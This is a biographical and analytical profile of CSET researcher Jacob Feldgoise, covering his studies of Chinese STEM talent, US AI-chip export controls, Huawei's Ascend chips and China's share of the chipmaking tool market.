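# Jacob Feldgoise: career, research and views on AI chips, export controls and technical talent

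## Education, career and role at CSET

Jacob Feldgoise is a senior data research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington. He studies the supply chains behind AI chips, the processors specialized for training or running AI models. He also studies US export controls, the government rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad or require a license to do so. His other subject, which he started with, is technical talent, meaning where scientists and AI workers train and where they end up. He publishes mostly with colleagues, most often with Hanna Dohmen, also at CSET, and journalists regularly ask him to explain chip technology and policy.

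### Education and career

Feldgoise studied policy and management at Carnegie Mellon University, according to CSET, and earned a bachelor's degree. He had a second major covering science and technology policy and a minor in Chinese studies. He spent a summer learning Mandarin in Shanghai on a Boren scholarship, which the US government gives to students of languages it considers important for national security. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, lists three early employers: the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and CSET. As a recent graduate, he also held a James C. Gaither Junior Fellowship at the Carnegie Endowment. The think tank gives no dates for the jobs or the fellowship, and the order of the three jobs is unclear.

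During that first period at CSET, he co-wrote papers on US-Chinese competition for talent and briefed the House and Senate Armed Services Committees on his findings. The oldest publication on his CSET staff page, an issue brief on whether foreign PhD graduates intended to stay in the United States, dates from April 2020. This suggests roughly when he was doing this work, but not when CSET hired him.

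He was back at CSET by December 2022, when CSET's (2022) roundup of staff press appearances listed him as a data research analyst. Tech Policy Press' *Jacob Feldgoise*, an undated contributor page, places him on CSET's Workforce and Compete teams. He was probably promoted to senior analyst between March 2025 and March 2026. The junior title still appears in the Institute for Progress' *Jacob Feldgoise*, a page attached to a March 2025 report on the AI workforce, though such pages can be out of date. The senior title appears in CSET's *Iran war halts Qatar helium output, threatening global tech supply chains*, a March 2026 notice of a news story. He was still at CSET in October 2026, when Tavenner (2026) interviewed him in *Should We Track AI Chips?* about his latest report.

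His early publications were about talent. He first showed signs of turning toward hardware in November 2022, in an opinion piece written with Krystal Jackson and Karson Elmgren of CSET and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It called for standard ways to account for the computing power that AI projects use. In 2023 he published papers on Chinese access to American chips through cloud computing, and by that December he was analyzing new export rules as they came out. His published biographies don't explain the shift. It may have been a response to demand for such analysis after the US government imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in 2022, but this is a guess. CSET still lists talent among his research interests.

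### CSET and the analyst's job

CSET opened in 2019 and is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Helen Toner, who helped found the center, became its interim executive director in September 2025. In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), she describes it as Washington's first think tank devoted entirely to security and emerging technology, and says it quickly grew into the largest organization in the world doing research on AI policy. Its teams cover military and government uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, AI governance, the workforce and foreign technology programs, and a data team works across all of these areas.

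CSET's money comes from foundations, companies and wealthy individuals. In 2025 Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the Hewlett, Smith Richardson and NobleReach foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and the defense contractor Leidos gave smaller sums. Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer and the company with the most obvious commercial stake in export policy, gave less than $15,000. Google, which also designs AI chips, might therefore be a more significant potential conflict of interest for Feldgoise's work. CSET says it accepts money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence. The 2025 donor list cannot show whether any donor has influenced a finding, or who paid to set the center up.

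CSET's *Data Research Analyst*, an advertisement for the post Feldgoise held before his promotion, describes a role linking the data team with the subject specialists. The analyst finds and evaluates data sources, prepares the data, chooses a method for drawing inferences from them, and reviews other people's code and analysis. The analyst also writes, builds charts and interactive tools, and helps brief officials. Applicants need a bachelor's degree and three to five years of relevant experience, including some with Python and the database query language SQL. They must submit samples of their code and prose. The advertisement was for two research areas other than Feldgoise's, so it is a better guide to his methods than to his subjects.

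The data team's Supply Chain Explorer, a public tool that maps who makes what in the semiconductor industry, is important to Feldgoise's chip research. In July 2025, he and Dohmen used its updated data to measure China's share of the market for chipmaking tools, the machines that make, test and package chips. The team also planned to publish technical details of more than 2,000 advanced semiconductors in 2026.

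### Co-authors

Dohmen is a senior research analyst at CSET who works on China's chip industry and the export controls aimed at it. In November 2025, Dohmen told CNBC that China was working hard to build up its chip production but still lagged significantly because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the necessary machines. Dohmen and Feldgoise have written studies of the industry and formal comments to the government on proposed export rules. In July 2024, they and Charles Kupchan, an international relations scholar at Georgetown, wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on the limits of the chip controls.

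Kyle Miller, third author of the 2026 report on tracking AI chips, is also a CSET researcher and speaks publicly on open-source AI. Zachary Arnold and Feldgoise both commented to the journal *Nature* on China's growing presence in basic research on future computing hardware. A report on the American drone market appears on the CSET pages of both Feldgoise and Christian Schoeberl, a former senior data research analyst. This suggests the two worked on it together, though CSET's lists of related content don't necessarily indicate authorship.

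### US chip controls since 2019

Nearly all of Feldgoise's work on chips concerns rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology. BIS uses the Entity List to restrict US exports to certain foreign organizations. Exports to anyone on the list need a license, which BIS usually refuses. The first Trump administration added Huawei and dozens of its affiliates to the list (Jones, 2025, *DeepSeek, Huawei, and how the US has struggled to limit Chinese tech*). Huawei is best known for phones and telecom equipment, but it also designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and slowing that effort became one aim of the controls the US has placed on the company since 2019.

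The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Without it, a listing would achieve little, because Huawei could order its chips from a factory in Taiwan. Chip factories nearly everywhere depend on American machines or software, so the rule can require a Taiwanese manufacturer to get a US license before it supplies a Chinese customer.

In 2022 BIS went further and restricted exports of the highest-performing AI chips to all buyers in China. It also restricted chipmaking tools, and in October 2023 it updated both sets of controls. The tools matter because a country that cannot buy advanced chips may try to make them. The hardest step to reproduce is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, which is then cut into chips. Analysts often compare chips by their theoretical peak speed, measured in TFLOPS, or trillions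 of arithmetic operations per second.

Since then, the government has both loosened and tightened its chip export rules. In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip in China in exchange for 15% of the revenue (NPR, 2025). In November 2026, the government tightened the rules again for Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which is unusual because the bureau normally writes these rules itself.

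Data centers now need a license to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many US-owned buyers are exempt. BIS considers chips more likely to leak to forbidden destinations from those five countries than from most others, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

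Enforcement has become a subject of its own in large part because of leakage. Feldgoise told Tavenner that two features of the trade help smugglers. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them manufactured elsewhere, where US law enforcement cannot easily act. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale. One proposed answer is location verification, which means checking that an exported chip is where its buyer is permitted to have it.

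### Press commentary

Feldgoise comments to the press on a wider range of topics than he publishes on. He mostly explains how something works or why a government is doing something, and he seldom says what the government should do.

He has commented several times on inference, the running of a trained AI model to answer users' requests. In late 2024, in ABC News' *Nvidia rivals focus on building a different kind of chip*, he said that demand for chips specialized in inference would grow as more people adopted AI models. He made a firmer prediction to *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025, in a remark reprinted by CSET, saying that computing power had gone mainly to training but would "shift much more toward inference" in the coming years. By March 2026 he had also contributed to a *Washington Post* article on what the demand for inference meant for US export rules and national security, according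 to CSET's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026).

In *The U.S. government is taking a stake in Intel* (Ruwitch, September 2025), Feldgoise gave two reasons why Washington wanted roughly a tenth of the ailing chipmaker. The first was the risk of a foreign supply shock, by which officials mainly mean a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that would shut down the factories of TSMC, which makes some 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The second was that someone might sabotage a foreign-made chip bound for an American missile and cause the missile to fail. These are reasons to want a healthy American manufacturer, but they don't show that buying shares is the way to get one. Jennifer Lind, a Dartmouth political scientist, warned in the same broadcast that state involvement tends to bring inefficiency and favoritism.

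In March 2026, Feldgoise explained to Chan (2026), for *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, how chip factories use helium. Iranian attacks had halted production in Qatar, the source of about 30% of the world's supply. Factories use the gas during etching, when they remove material from a wafer to form transistors. The wafer has to stay at a constant temperature, and helium conducts heat very well, so factories blow it over the back of the wafer to carry heat away. Feldgoise expected chipmakers to pay more for helium if they had to, because it is a small part of the cost of producing a chip.

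That is sound but incomplete. Being willing to pay more helps a chipmaker outbid a party balloon seller, and a helium consultant in the same article expected suppliers to prioritize chipmaking and medicine anyway. But a higher price could not quickly free the roughly 200 special transport containers stuck in the Middle East. South Korea's chipmakers were the most exposed to that kind of delay because about 65% of the country's helium came from Qatar.

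Feldgoise contributed to a *New York Times* article on May 12, 2026, about efforts by Huawei, the AI developer DeepSeek and others to build alternatives to American chips, according to CSET's *China Seeks A.I. Independence, Weakening Trump's Leverage* (2026).

Feldgoise commented on staff cuts at BIS in a Bloomberg investigation, which CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) dates to April 10, 2026. TTNews also ran the investigation as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024. Feldgoise said the cuts left the agency less able to write and revise rules, foresee their unintended effects, and process licenses on time, and that the resulting backlogs could disrupt trade.

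The figures on delays in TTNews mostly support Feldgoise. Member companies of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, waited an average of 76 days for licenses to ship to allied countries in the first half of 2025, about double the average processing time in fiscal 2023. The number of licenses BIS processed fell by about a quarter in 2025, but that is weaker evidence, because a person familiar with the agency said applications had dropped by 15% and a 43-day government shutdown had disrupted its work. Several insiders also blamed senior officials for insisting on reviewing routine cases themselves, a problem more staff would not fix. His concern about rule-writing looks harder to answer. Congress raised the agency's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement posts, with little for the unit that drafts rules and decides on licenses.

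## Research on scientific and AI talent

Feldgoise's early research bears on a dispute over whether the United States gains more by attracting foreign scientists, including Chinese nationals, or by restricting them for security reasons. He and his co-authors mostly counted students, graduates, scientists recruited by China and, later, job openings. Their counts cast doubt on some popular claims made in favor of restriction, but they can't settle the dispute because none of these studies measured how much useful technology China obtains through people who study or work in the United States.

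### The case for restriction

A 2018 Pentagon report warned that Chinese students at American universities often become expert in technologies that important military systems later depend on. In *US–China STEM Talent “Decoupling”* (2020), Remco Zwetsloot, who wrote two of the early CSET studies with Feldgoise, explains the reasoning of officials who share this worry. He writes that many of them accept that almost no students arrive intending to steal anything, but argue that the Chinese government can force its citizens to collect information, or that students may pass on valuable knowledge without realizing it. Background checks would not remove the risk if it comes from ordinary learning.

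The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China's ruling Communist Party, objects to Pentagon-funded research with Chinese universities and laboratories that serve the military. The committee identified about 1,400 Pentagon-funded projects involving Chinese entities or researchers connected to them, according to Datenna's *Research Security with Chinese Entities Continues to Trouble U.S. Institutions* (2026). About 700 of these involved universities tied to China's military. In another report, the committee argued that scientific openness depends on mutual trust, which is missing when a state directs research toward military and economic goals.

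Strider Technologies (2022) studied scientists who returned to China from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, including 98 postdoctoral researchers and 49 visiting scholars. Strider, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, says that alumni have since helped China develop hypersonic weapons and warheads that penetrate deep underground. It concedes that such visitors don't see the laboratory's most sensitive work.

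This evidence is mostly about researchers and institutional partnerships. Zwetsloot likewise found that most known cases of worrying conduct involved fairly senior scholars, although politicians talked more about students. In May 2020 the first Trump administration suspended visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. By that fall the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas, according to *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* (Burke, 2021). One bill in Congress would have barred all Chinese graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

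### Counting Chinese students

Nobody knew exactly how many people such a ban would affect. Widely cited government estimates suggested that Chinese nationals made up 25% of STEM graduate students and 15% of STEM undergraduates at US universities. No single database had all the data needed to check this, so Feldgoise and Zwetsloot combined four in *Estimating the Number of Chinese STEM Students in the United States* (October 2020). They put the shares at 16% and 2%, according to CSET's summary.

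The graduate estimate starts with the number of Chinese graduate students in each field in 2018, which the National Science Board publishes. In computer science there were 16,990. That figure lumps master's and PhD students together, but other federal data show about four international master's students in computer science for every international PhD student. Feldgoise and Zwetsloot assumed that Chinese students divided in the same proportion, which gave 13,608 master's students and 3,382 PhD students. They then repeated the calculation for five other fields and added up the results, which Zwetsloot reproduces:

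| Field | Chinese graduate students | Master's (estimate) | PhD (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural sciences | 1,400 | 511 | 889 |
| Biological sciences | 5,980 | 1,585 | 4,395 |
| Computer sciences | 16,990 | 13,608 | 3,382 |
| Engineering | 31,450 | 16,448 | 15,002 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 12,740 | 7,440 | 5,300 |
| Physical sciences | 7,500 | 892 | 6,608 |
| Total | 76,060 | 40,484 | 35,576 |

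They had to work field by field because the ratio of PhD to master's students varies so much. In the physical sciences, it is about seven to one. Finally, they divided the 76,060 by the number of all STEM graduate students in the country to get 16%. The same calculation for 45,720 Chinese undergraduates gave 2%.

Feldgoise and Zwetsloot expressed high confidence in the two percentages, which seems fair because neither depends on the assumption about master's and PhD students. The split between those two groups is less certain, because Chinese students may choose PhD programs more or less often than other foreign students do. About 5,000 Chinese nationals a year earned American STEM PhDs in 2015–2017, so the estimate implies about seven enrolled PhD students for every one who graduates each year. That is a little high for a degree that usually takes five or six years, but plausible if enrollment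 was growing and some students dropped out.

Zwetsloot thought the Pentagon unit that produced the 25% figure had probably misread secondary sources. The correction matters for estimating what universities would lose under a ban, but a smaller share of students doesn't necessarily mean a smaller security risk. In a column excerpted by CSET, the editor of a defense magazine used Feldgoise and Zwetsloot's totals to argue that Chinese students were a problem. Their count also excludes Chinese postdocs and visiting researchers, who worry security officials most. Zwetsloot estimated very roughly that 30,000 or more of them were working in STEM in the United States.

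The numbers are now out of date. Chinese enrollment across all subjects fell from about 370,000 in 2019 to 277,000 in 2023–24, according to InGenius Prep, an admissions consultancy citing the standard annual survey.

### Who stays and who goes back

Much of the case for openness to international students depends on whether they stay after they graduate. If most went home, the United States would be training a competitor's workforce. Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham (2020), in *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates*, examined this using the National Science Foundation's annual survey of everyone who earns a PhD from an American university. More than 90% of graduates respond, and they report where they intend to live in the year after graduation.

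In 2017, 87% of international graduates in computer science and 85% in engineering intended to stay in the United States. Agriculture had the lowest rate, at 69%. Graduates from Iran, India and China were the most likely to plan to stay, while those from richer places such as the European Union were less likely to, at about 75%.

Zwetsloot and colleagues concluded that there was little sign of a "reverse brain drain" to China. The share of Chinese graduates intending to stay in the United States fell from an average of 95% in 2000–2005 to 87% in 2012–2017, but most of the drop came before 2010. The number of Chinese graduates grew over the same period from about 2,700 to 4,600 a year. These figures imply that the number intending to stay rose from roughly 2,600 to 4,000 a year, and the number intending to leave from about 140 to 600. People who noticed more Chinese scientists going home may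 therefore have been right, even though the United States was also keeping many more of them.

The survey covers only PhD graduates and records their intentions, which are weaker evidence than actual moves. Later data on where people live mostly support the brief. A 2022 CSET follow-up by Zwetsloot, Dunham and their colleague Jack Corrigan found that 77% of international STEM PhD graduates from 2000–2015 were still in the United States in 2017. Jauregui-Volpe, in *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering*, cites newer federal figures showing that 32,650 (73%) of the 44,450 visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2017–2019 still lived in the country in 2023.

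Future graduates may be less likely to stay in the United States. In surveys by FWD.us, an advocacy group, the share of prospective advanced STEM students who wanted to stay and work there for at least four years fell between 2021 and 2024. The share also fell for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, so American policy is probably not the whole explanation.

*The Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military* (CSET, 2020), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Feldgoise, examines a Chinese program that offered money and posts in China to promising young researchers working abroad. From public lists, they identified 3,586 people selected between 2011 and 2018, and recorded where each worked and which Chinese institution had offered a post. Two thirds were working in the United States. About 300, or 8%, received offers from 11 institutions that belong to China's defense industry or have close ties to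 it. Another 14% received offers from laboratories of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and most of the rest from leading civilian universities.

The 8% depends heavily on how broadly one defines the defense industry. Burke cites an Australian study that found well over a hundred Chinese institutions with notable military or intelligence ties, and argues that all or nearly all major Chinese universities do something for military-civil fusion. By that standard, most of the awardees might count as a security concern, but Burke concludes that a test nearly every Chinese university fails is too broad to be a good basis for refusing visas. The study also records offers, which some people may have declined, and an offer doesn't show what research someone went on to do.

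The program was fairly small, recruiting roughly 300 people a year from the United States, but it selected for talent. A later study found that awardees became more productive because they had more funding and larger teams, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). The US government still lists the wider Thousand Talents Plan as a dangerous talent program, even though China reorganized it in 2019, according to *Fiscal Year 2024 Lists in Response to Section 1286* (2025).

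Researchers who favor openness acknowledge its security risks. In its description of the Youth Thousand Talents study, CSET calls concerns about Chinese recruitment for military-supporting roles "legitimate". Corrigan, a co-author of the 2022 follow-up on stay rates, told Axios (2022) that research security still mattered despite the high rates. Zwetsloot accepted that openness always carries risk but judged that large cuts in the number of Chinese students and researchers would probably hurt the United States. This was partly because much advanced research happens in other countries, where China could look for the same knowledge unless US allies imposed similar limits.

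### Demand for AI workers in China

China has been trying to build its own AI workforce, and Feldgoise contributed to two briefs that used job advertisements to measure demand for these workers. *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues, 2022) introduced the dataset of 6.8 million advertisements, collected from four Chinese job boards between April and July 2021.

In *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (2023), Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise selected about 955,000 job advertisements for technical occupations whose skills are useful in AI development, then searched the titles and descriptions for AI keywords, which left 58,229. Of these, 78% were in three rich regions around Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. Shandong had the most university AI degree programs of any province, with 33, but ranked ninth for AI jobs, so some of its graduates probably have to move to find suitable work.

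The number of AI jobs depends greatly on how they are defined. Almost 31% of advertisements were for occupations that could contribute to AI, including sales and legal roles, but under 1% were for technical jobs that mentioned an AI keyword. Even this narrow group is quite broad, since about a third of its advertisements mentioned robotics.

Peterson and colleagues also looked for military demand and found only 81 advertisements, 79 from nine universities with defense ties and two from the armed forces. They warned against reading this as low demand, because the military probably recruits through its own job boards, university fairs and internal channels. They found 2,877 advertisements with surveillance keywords, but the keywords included techniques such as speech recognition, which has many commercial uses. The data are also a single snapshot from 2021. Epoch AI's *What we learned from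 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* is more recent and specific, and uses job advertisements to infer the strategies of Chinese AI companies.

### Recruiting abroad and training at home

In 2025 Feldgoise moved from measuring talent to recommending policy. He co-wrote *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, 2025) with Matthias Oschinski of CSET, Jeremy Neufeld of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, and the immigration lawyer Sophie Alcorn. They sent their 11 recommendations to the White House on March 15, while it was preparing its AI Action Plan, and the Institute for Progress published them four days later.

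Five recommendations would speed up immigration procedures. For example, the government could add AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of occupations short of American workers that currently covers only nurses and physical therapists. Employers could then skip a slow labor certification, which would move AI workers ahead of other applicants without creating more green cards. Another proposal would increase supply by reissuing more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized but the government never used. Other recommendations would clarify that people on visas for extraordinary ability may seek permanent residence, and give their spouses work permits.

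In the last three recommendations, recruitment is a security measure. The Pentagon would identify leading AI researchers, including some at Chinese laboratories, and try to hire them, much as the United States recruited German rocket scientists after the Second World War. It would also use more of the 100 visas set aside for its research projects, of which it was filling only about 30%. The third recommendation is clearer guidance on export controls for immigrants who want to start companies based on their inventions. Supporters of restriction would first ask how the Pentagon would screen recruits from Chinese laboratories, which Oschinski and colleagues don't explain.

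Their evidence that change is needed is stronger than their evidence for any particular change. They cite a CSET finding that 66% of 50 promising American AI startups had an immigrant founder, and a survey in which a third of AI PhD graduates who had left the country called immigration constraints highly relevant to that decision. But they don't estimate how many more people any of the 11 changes would attract or keep.

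It is unclear whether the government has acted on most of the recommendations. It has moved in the opposite direction on the H-1B, a common temporary visa for skilled workers. President Trump raised the application fee to $100,000, and the administration proposed favoring applicants with higher wages, according to CSET's notices of press commentary by its analyst Luke Koslosky. A large AI company can probably afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a startup or a university might not be able to.

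The administration has also emphasized training Americans, including through two executive orders issued in April 2025, according to CSET's *Workforce*. Feldgoise had just studied apprenticeships, which combine paid work with classroom teaching. In *The State of AI-Related Apprenticeships*, Koslosky and Feldgoise (2025) used Labor Department records to count 19,257 new apprentices in AI-related occupations from 2013 through 2023. Of those whose apprenticeships had ended by then, 68% had completed them, compared with 41% across all civilian apprenticeships. Black apprentices were well represented, but women and Hispanic workers were not.

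The completion rate may be high partly because most technology apprenticeships last about a year. About two thirds of American apprentices are in construction trades, where training usually takes several years and leaves more time to drop out. Koslosky and Feldgoise say that the number of new AI-related apprentices grew by 250% a year, but it rose from 155 in 2013 to 4,047 in 2023, which is about 39% a year when compounded. Their average probably gives great weight to early jumps from a tiny base. The number fell in 2023, partly because a government campaign had brought in many cybersecurity apprentices the year before.

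"AI-related" is defined broadly here. The most common occupations were application developer, computer programmer and cybersecurity support technician, and Koslosky and Feldgoise say that these apprentices don't necessarily work on AI. Later CSET research counts only jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI. Apprenti, which runs technology apprenticeships, has announced a program specifically in AI for working adults. Such programs could increase the supply of technicians and programmers, but apprentices are a poor substitute for the PhD-level researchers at the center of the immigration dispute.

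## Measuring China's progress in AI chips and chipmaking tools

Feldgoise and Dohmen have tried to measure how well China can make AI chips and chipmaking tools without American help. They conclude that China is advancing despite US export controls, but that manufacturing, especially lithography, holds it back. Later evidence mostly supports them, but it undercuts their assumption about who made Huawei's chips and suggests that a memory shortage has recently limited Huawei more than lithography has.

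### How Huawei improved its Ascend chip

In a 2024 study for CSET, Feldgoise and Dohmen compared two generations of Huawei's Ascend 910 chip, using documents for the chips and for more than 20 servers that contain them. Huawei released the original 910 in 2019, and TSMC made it on a 7-nanometer manufacturing process (lower numbers mean denser transistors). The Foreign Direct Product Rule cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The successor, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022.

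The rated peak speed of Huawei's Ascend chips rose from 320 to 400 TFLOPS. Nvidia's A100, the state of the art in 2020, reaches 312. Feldgoise and Dohmen attributed 40 of the extra 80 TFLOPS to a faster clock, which gives the chip more cycles per second, and another 20 to a second vector unit that Huawei added to each AI core. An Ascend chip has a few dozen of these cores, which do its calculations. In each core, the vector units support a matrix unit that does most of the calculations.

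The last 20 TFLOPS came from a change in counting. Huawei had counted only matrix operations for the old chip but both matrix and vector operations for the new one. The old chip would have reached 340 TFLOPS by the new method, so the real improvement was 60 TFLOPS.

Feldgoise and Dohmen calculated the peak speed of each 910B model with this formula:

TFLOPS = 8,704 operations per cycle per core × number of cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

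The 910B3 has 20 active cores. At 1.8 GHz, the formula gives 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000, or about 313 TFLOPS, which matches Huawei's figure. But Huawei's documents listed the clock speed as 1.65 GHz, which would give only 287 TFLOPS and make the 910B3 identical to the 910B4, a model Huawei rated at 280. Feldgoise and Dohmen concluded that 1.65 was an error and used 1.8, the clock speed of the 910B2, instead. They are probably right, but because they chose a value that makes the formula match Huawei's figure, the 910B3 can't also be used to test the formula.

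The new chip was faster even though it had 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the original. If the fastest version of each chip used the most cores, performance per core rose from about 10 TFLOPS to 16. The 40 TFLOPS credited to clock speed therefore seem to be what remained after subtracting the performance Huawei lost by using fewer cores.

Feldgoise and Dohmen took the missing cores as a sign of trouble at SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, which they believed had made the 910B. A flaw in the silicon can ruin one core and leave the rest of the chip usable, so designers often switch off the bad cores and sell the chip anyway. If the 910B was designed with 32 cores like its predecessor, SMIC's yield, the share of its output that works, was probably low. Or Huawei may have designed a smaller chip to get more chips out of SMIC's scarce 7-nanometer capacity. Removing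 six cores from the original design, for example, would raise the number of chips per wafer from 120 to 131.

Either way, they judged that export controls had "almost certainly slowed" Huawei. The company had spent at least two years on a chip about 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while Nvidia's H100 was three times as fast as the A100 it succeeded.

### The chips that TSMC made

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI product and found a 910B chip that TSMC had made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the same dies can go into the 910B or the newer 910C, which contains two.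 Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo.

This weakens the claim that Huawei had moved production of its best AI chip to China. SMIC did make Ascend dies, but Patel and colleagues say Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without TSMC's. It also weakens the argument based on missing cores. TSMC's yields are better than SMIC's, so poor yield is a less obvious explanation for missing cores in a chip that both companies made. Huawei may have designed the 910B around SMIC's limits and then ordered the same design from TSMC, but the number of cores can't establish that.

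It also looks doubtful that Huawei had shrunk the chip. Epoch AI puts each die in the 910C at about 665 square millimeters, compared with 456 for the main die of the original 910. If the 910B uses the same die as the 910C, that die is almost 50% larger than the original's. Feldgoise and Dohmen had noted that extra on-chip memory probably made the die bigger, so cutting cores might only have limited how much it grew.

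Their breakdown of the speed increase still holds, since it doesn't depend on which factory made the chip. Their broader conclusion that manufacturing was holding Huawei back also holds, because Huawei would have had little reason to buy from TSMC in secret if SMIC could have supplied enough good chips. Patel and colleagues also described SMIC's 7-nanometer yields as poor in September 2025. Epoch AI makes a similar inference about the 2026 Ascend 950, for which Huawei cut the size of each die to about 400 square millimeters. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a flaw, and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC.

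CSET's version of the 2024 study still attributes the 910B to SMIC and carries no correction. Feldgoise and Dohmen don't appear to have responded publicly to the TSMC findings.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also noted that Huawei's documents first described a 910C with 50 cores and later one with 24, which they thought might reflect manufacturing problems. Patel and colleagues estimated that the 910C would make up 653,000 of the 805,000 Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025, which suggests that any setback was temporary.

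### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is almost the same, at 800,000. For 2026 its median estimate is 1.5 million, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider because Huawei's chips are slower. Measured by theoretical speed, Huawei's estimated 2026 output equals about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure is 6%. Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

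Patel and colleagues had been more pessimistic about 2026. They expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025, but predicted that Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect. Patel and colleagues thought that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026, and that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000.

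The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Epoch AI also thinks Chinese HBM will support only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million Ascends it forecasts are a version with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for the leading AI models. Most of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The total is therefore a poor measure of what China can make by itself.

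Feldgoise and Dohmen had emphasized SMIC's yield and capacity rather than memory, and they may still prove right about the longer term. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, after which the weakness of each chip will matter more. The chips are weaker largely because SMIC lacks the lithography machines it would need to print transistors as densely as TSMC does.

### China's share of the tool market

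Feldgoise and Dohmen studied chipmaking tools in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, which CSET published in July 2025. They used a TechInsights database to calculate each country's share of worldwide sales. The database combines revenue reported by toolmakers with public information and TechInsights' own modeling.

CSET's Supply Chain Explorer also uses the results. Feldgoise helped test the tool and write its documentation, according to *Supply Chain Explorer* by ETO, the CSET team that runs it. The Explorer assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Mattson Technology, for example, is based in the United States but counts as Chinese because a Beijing investor bought it in 2016. Largely because of Mattson, China tied with Japan for first place in dry stripping tools, a niche worth about $300 million a year.

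Larger categories show more about China's own toolmakers. Between 2019 and 2024, China's share of the market for deposition tools rose from 2% to 7%. In dry etching, a market worth about $18.5 billion, it gained 9 percentage points to reach 11%, split almost evenly between Naura and AMEC. In lithography it gained almost nothing. Dutch companies, chiefly ASML, held 79% of that market and Japanese companies 17%. China had only 4% even in i-line machines, an old type of lithography tool for less advanced chips.

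In September 2026 Dohmen and Feldgoise added figures for 2025 in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026):

| Type of tool | What it does | Change in China's share, 2019–2024 | China's share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) | Flattens the wafer | +8 points | 12.6% |
| Etch and clean | Cuts patterns into the wafer and removes residue | +6 points | 10.2% |
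| Deposition | Coats the wafer with thin layers | +6 points | 9.8% |
| Lithography | Prints circuit patterns | Almost none | 0.2% |

China's biggest gain in 2025, 2.8 points, was in ion implanters, which change the electrical properties of silicon by firing charged atoms into it. China had lost ground in that category over the previous five years. In 2025 it lost share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools. Those losses cast some doubt on Feldgoise and Dohmen's prediction the year before, when they had pointed to gains in test tools and advanced packaging as a sign of China's future strength.

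The categories also combine tools that vary in how hard they are to make. China had less than 1% of the market in 2024 for atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time for the most advanced chips.

### What market share leaves out

Feldgoise and Dohmen warn that market share lags behind innovation and can't show whether a company has mastered a particular technology. Their data also omit tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself. This could matter a lot for Huawei, which, according to Patel and colleagues, has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. American Affairs (2026) describes a Huawei-led network of thousands of affiliated companies that competes with China's traditional toolmakers for money and influence.

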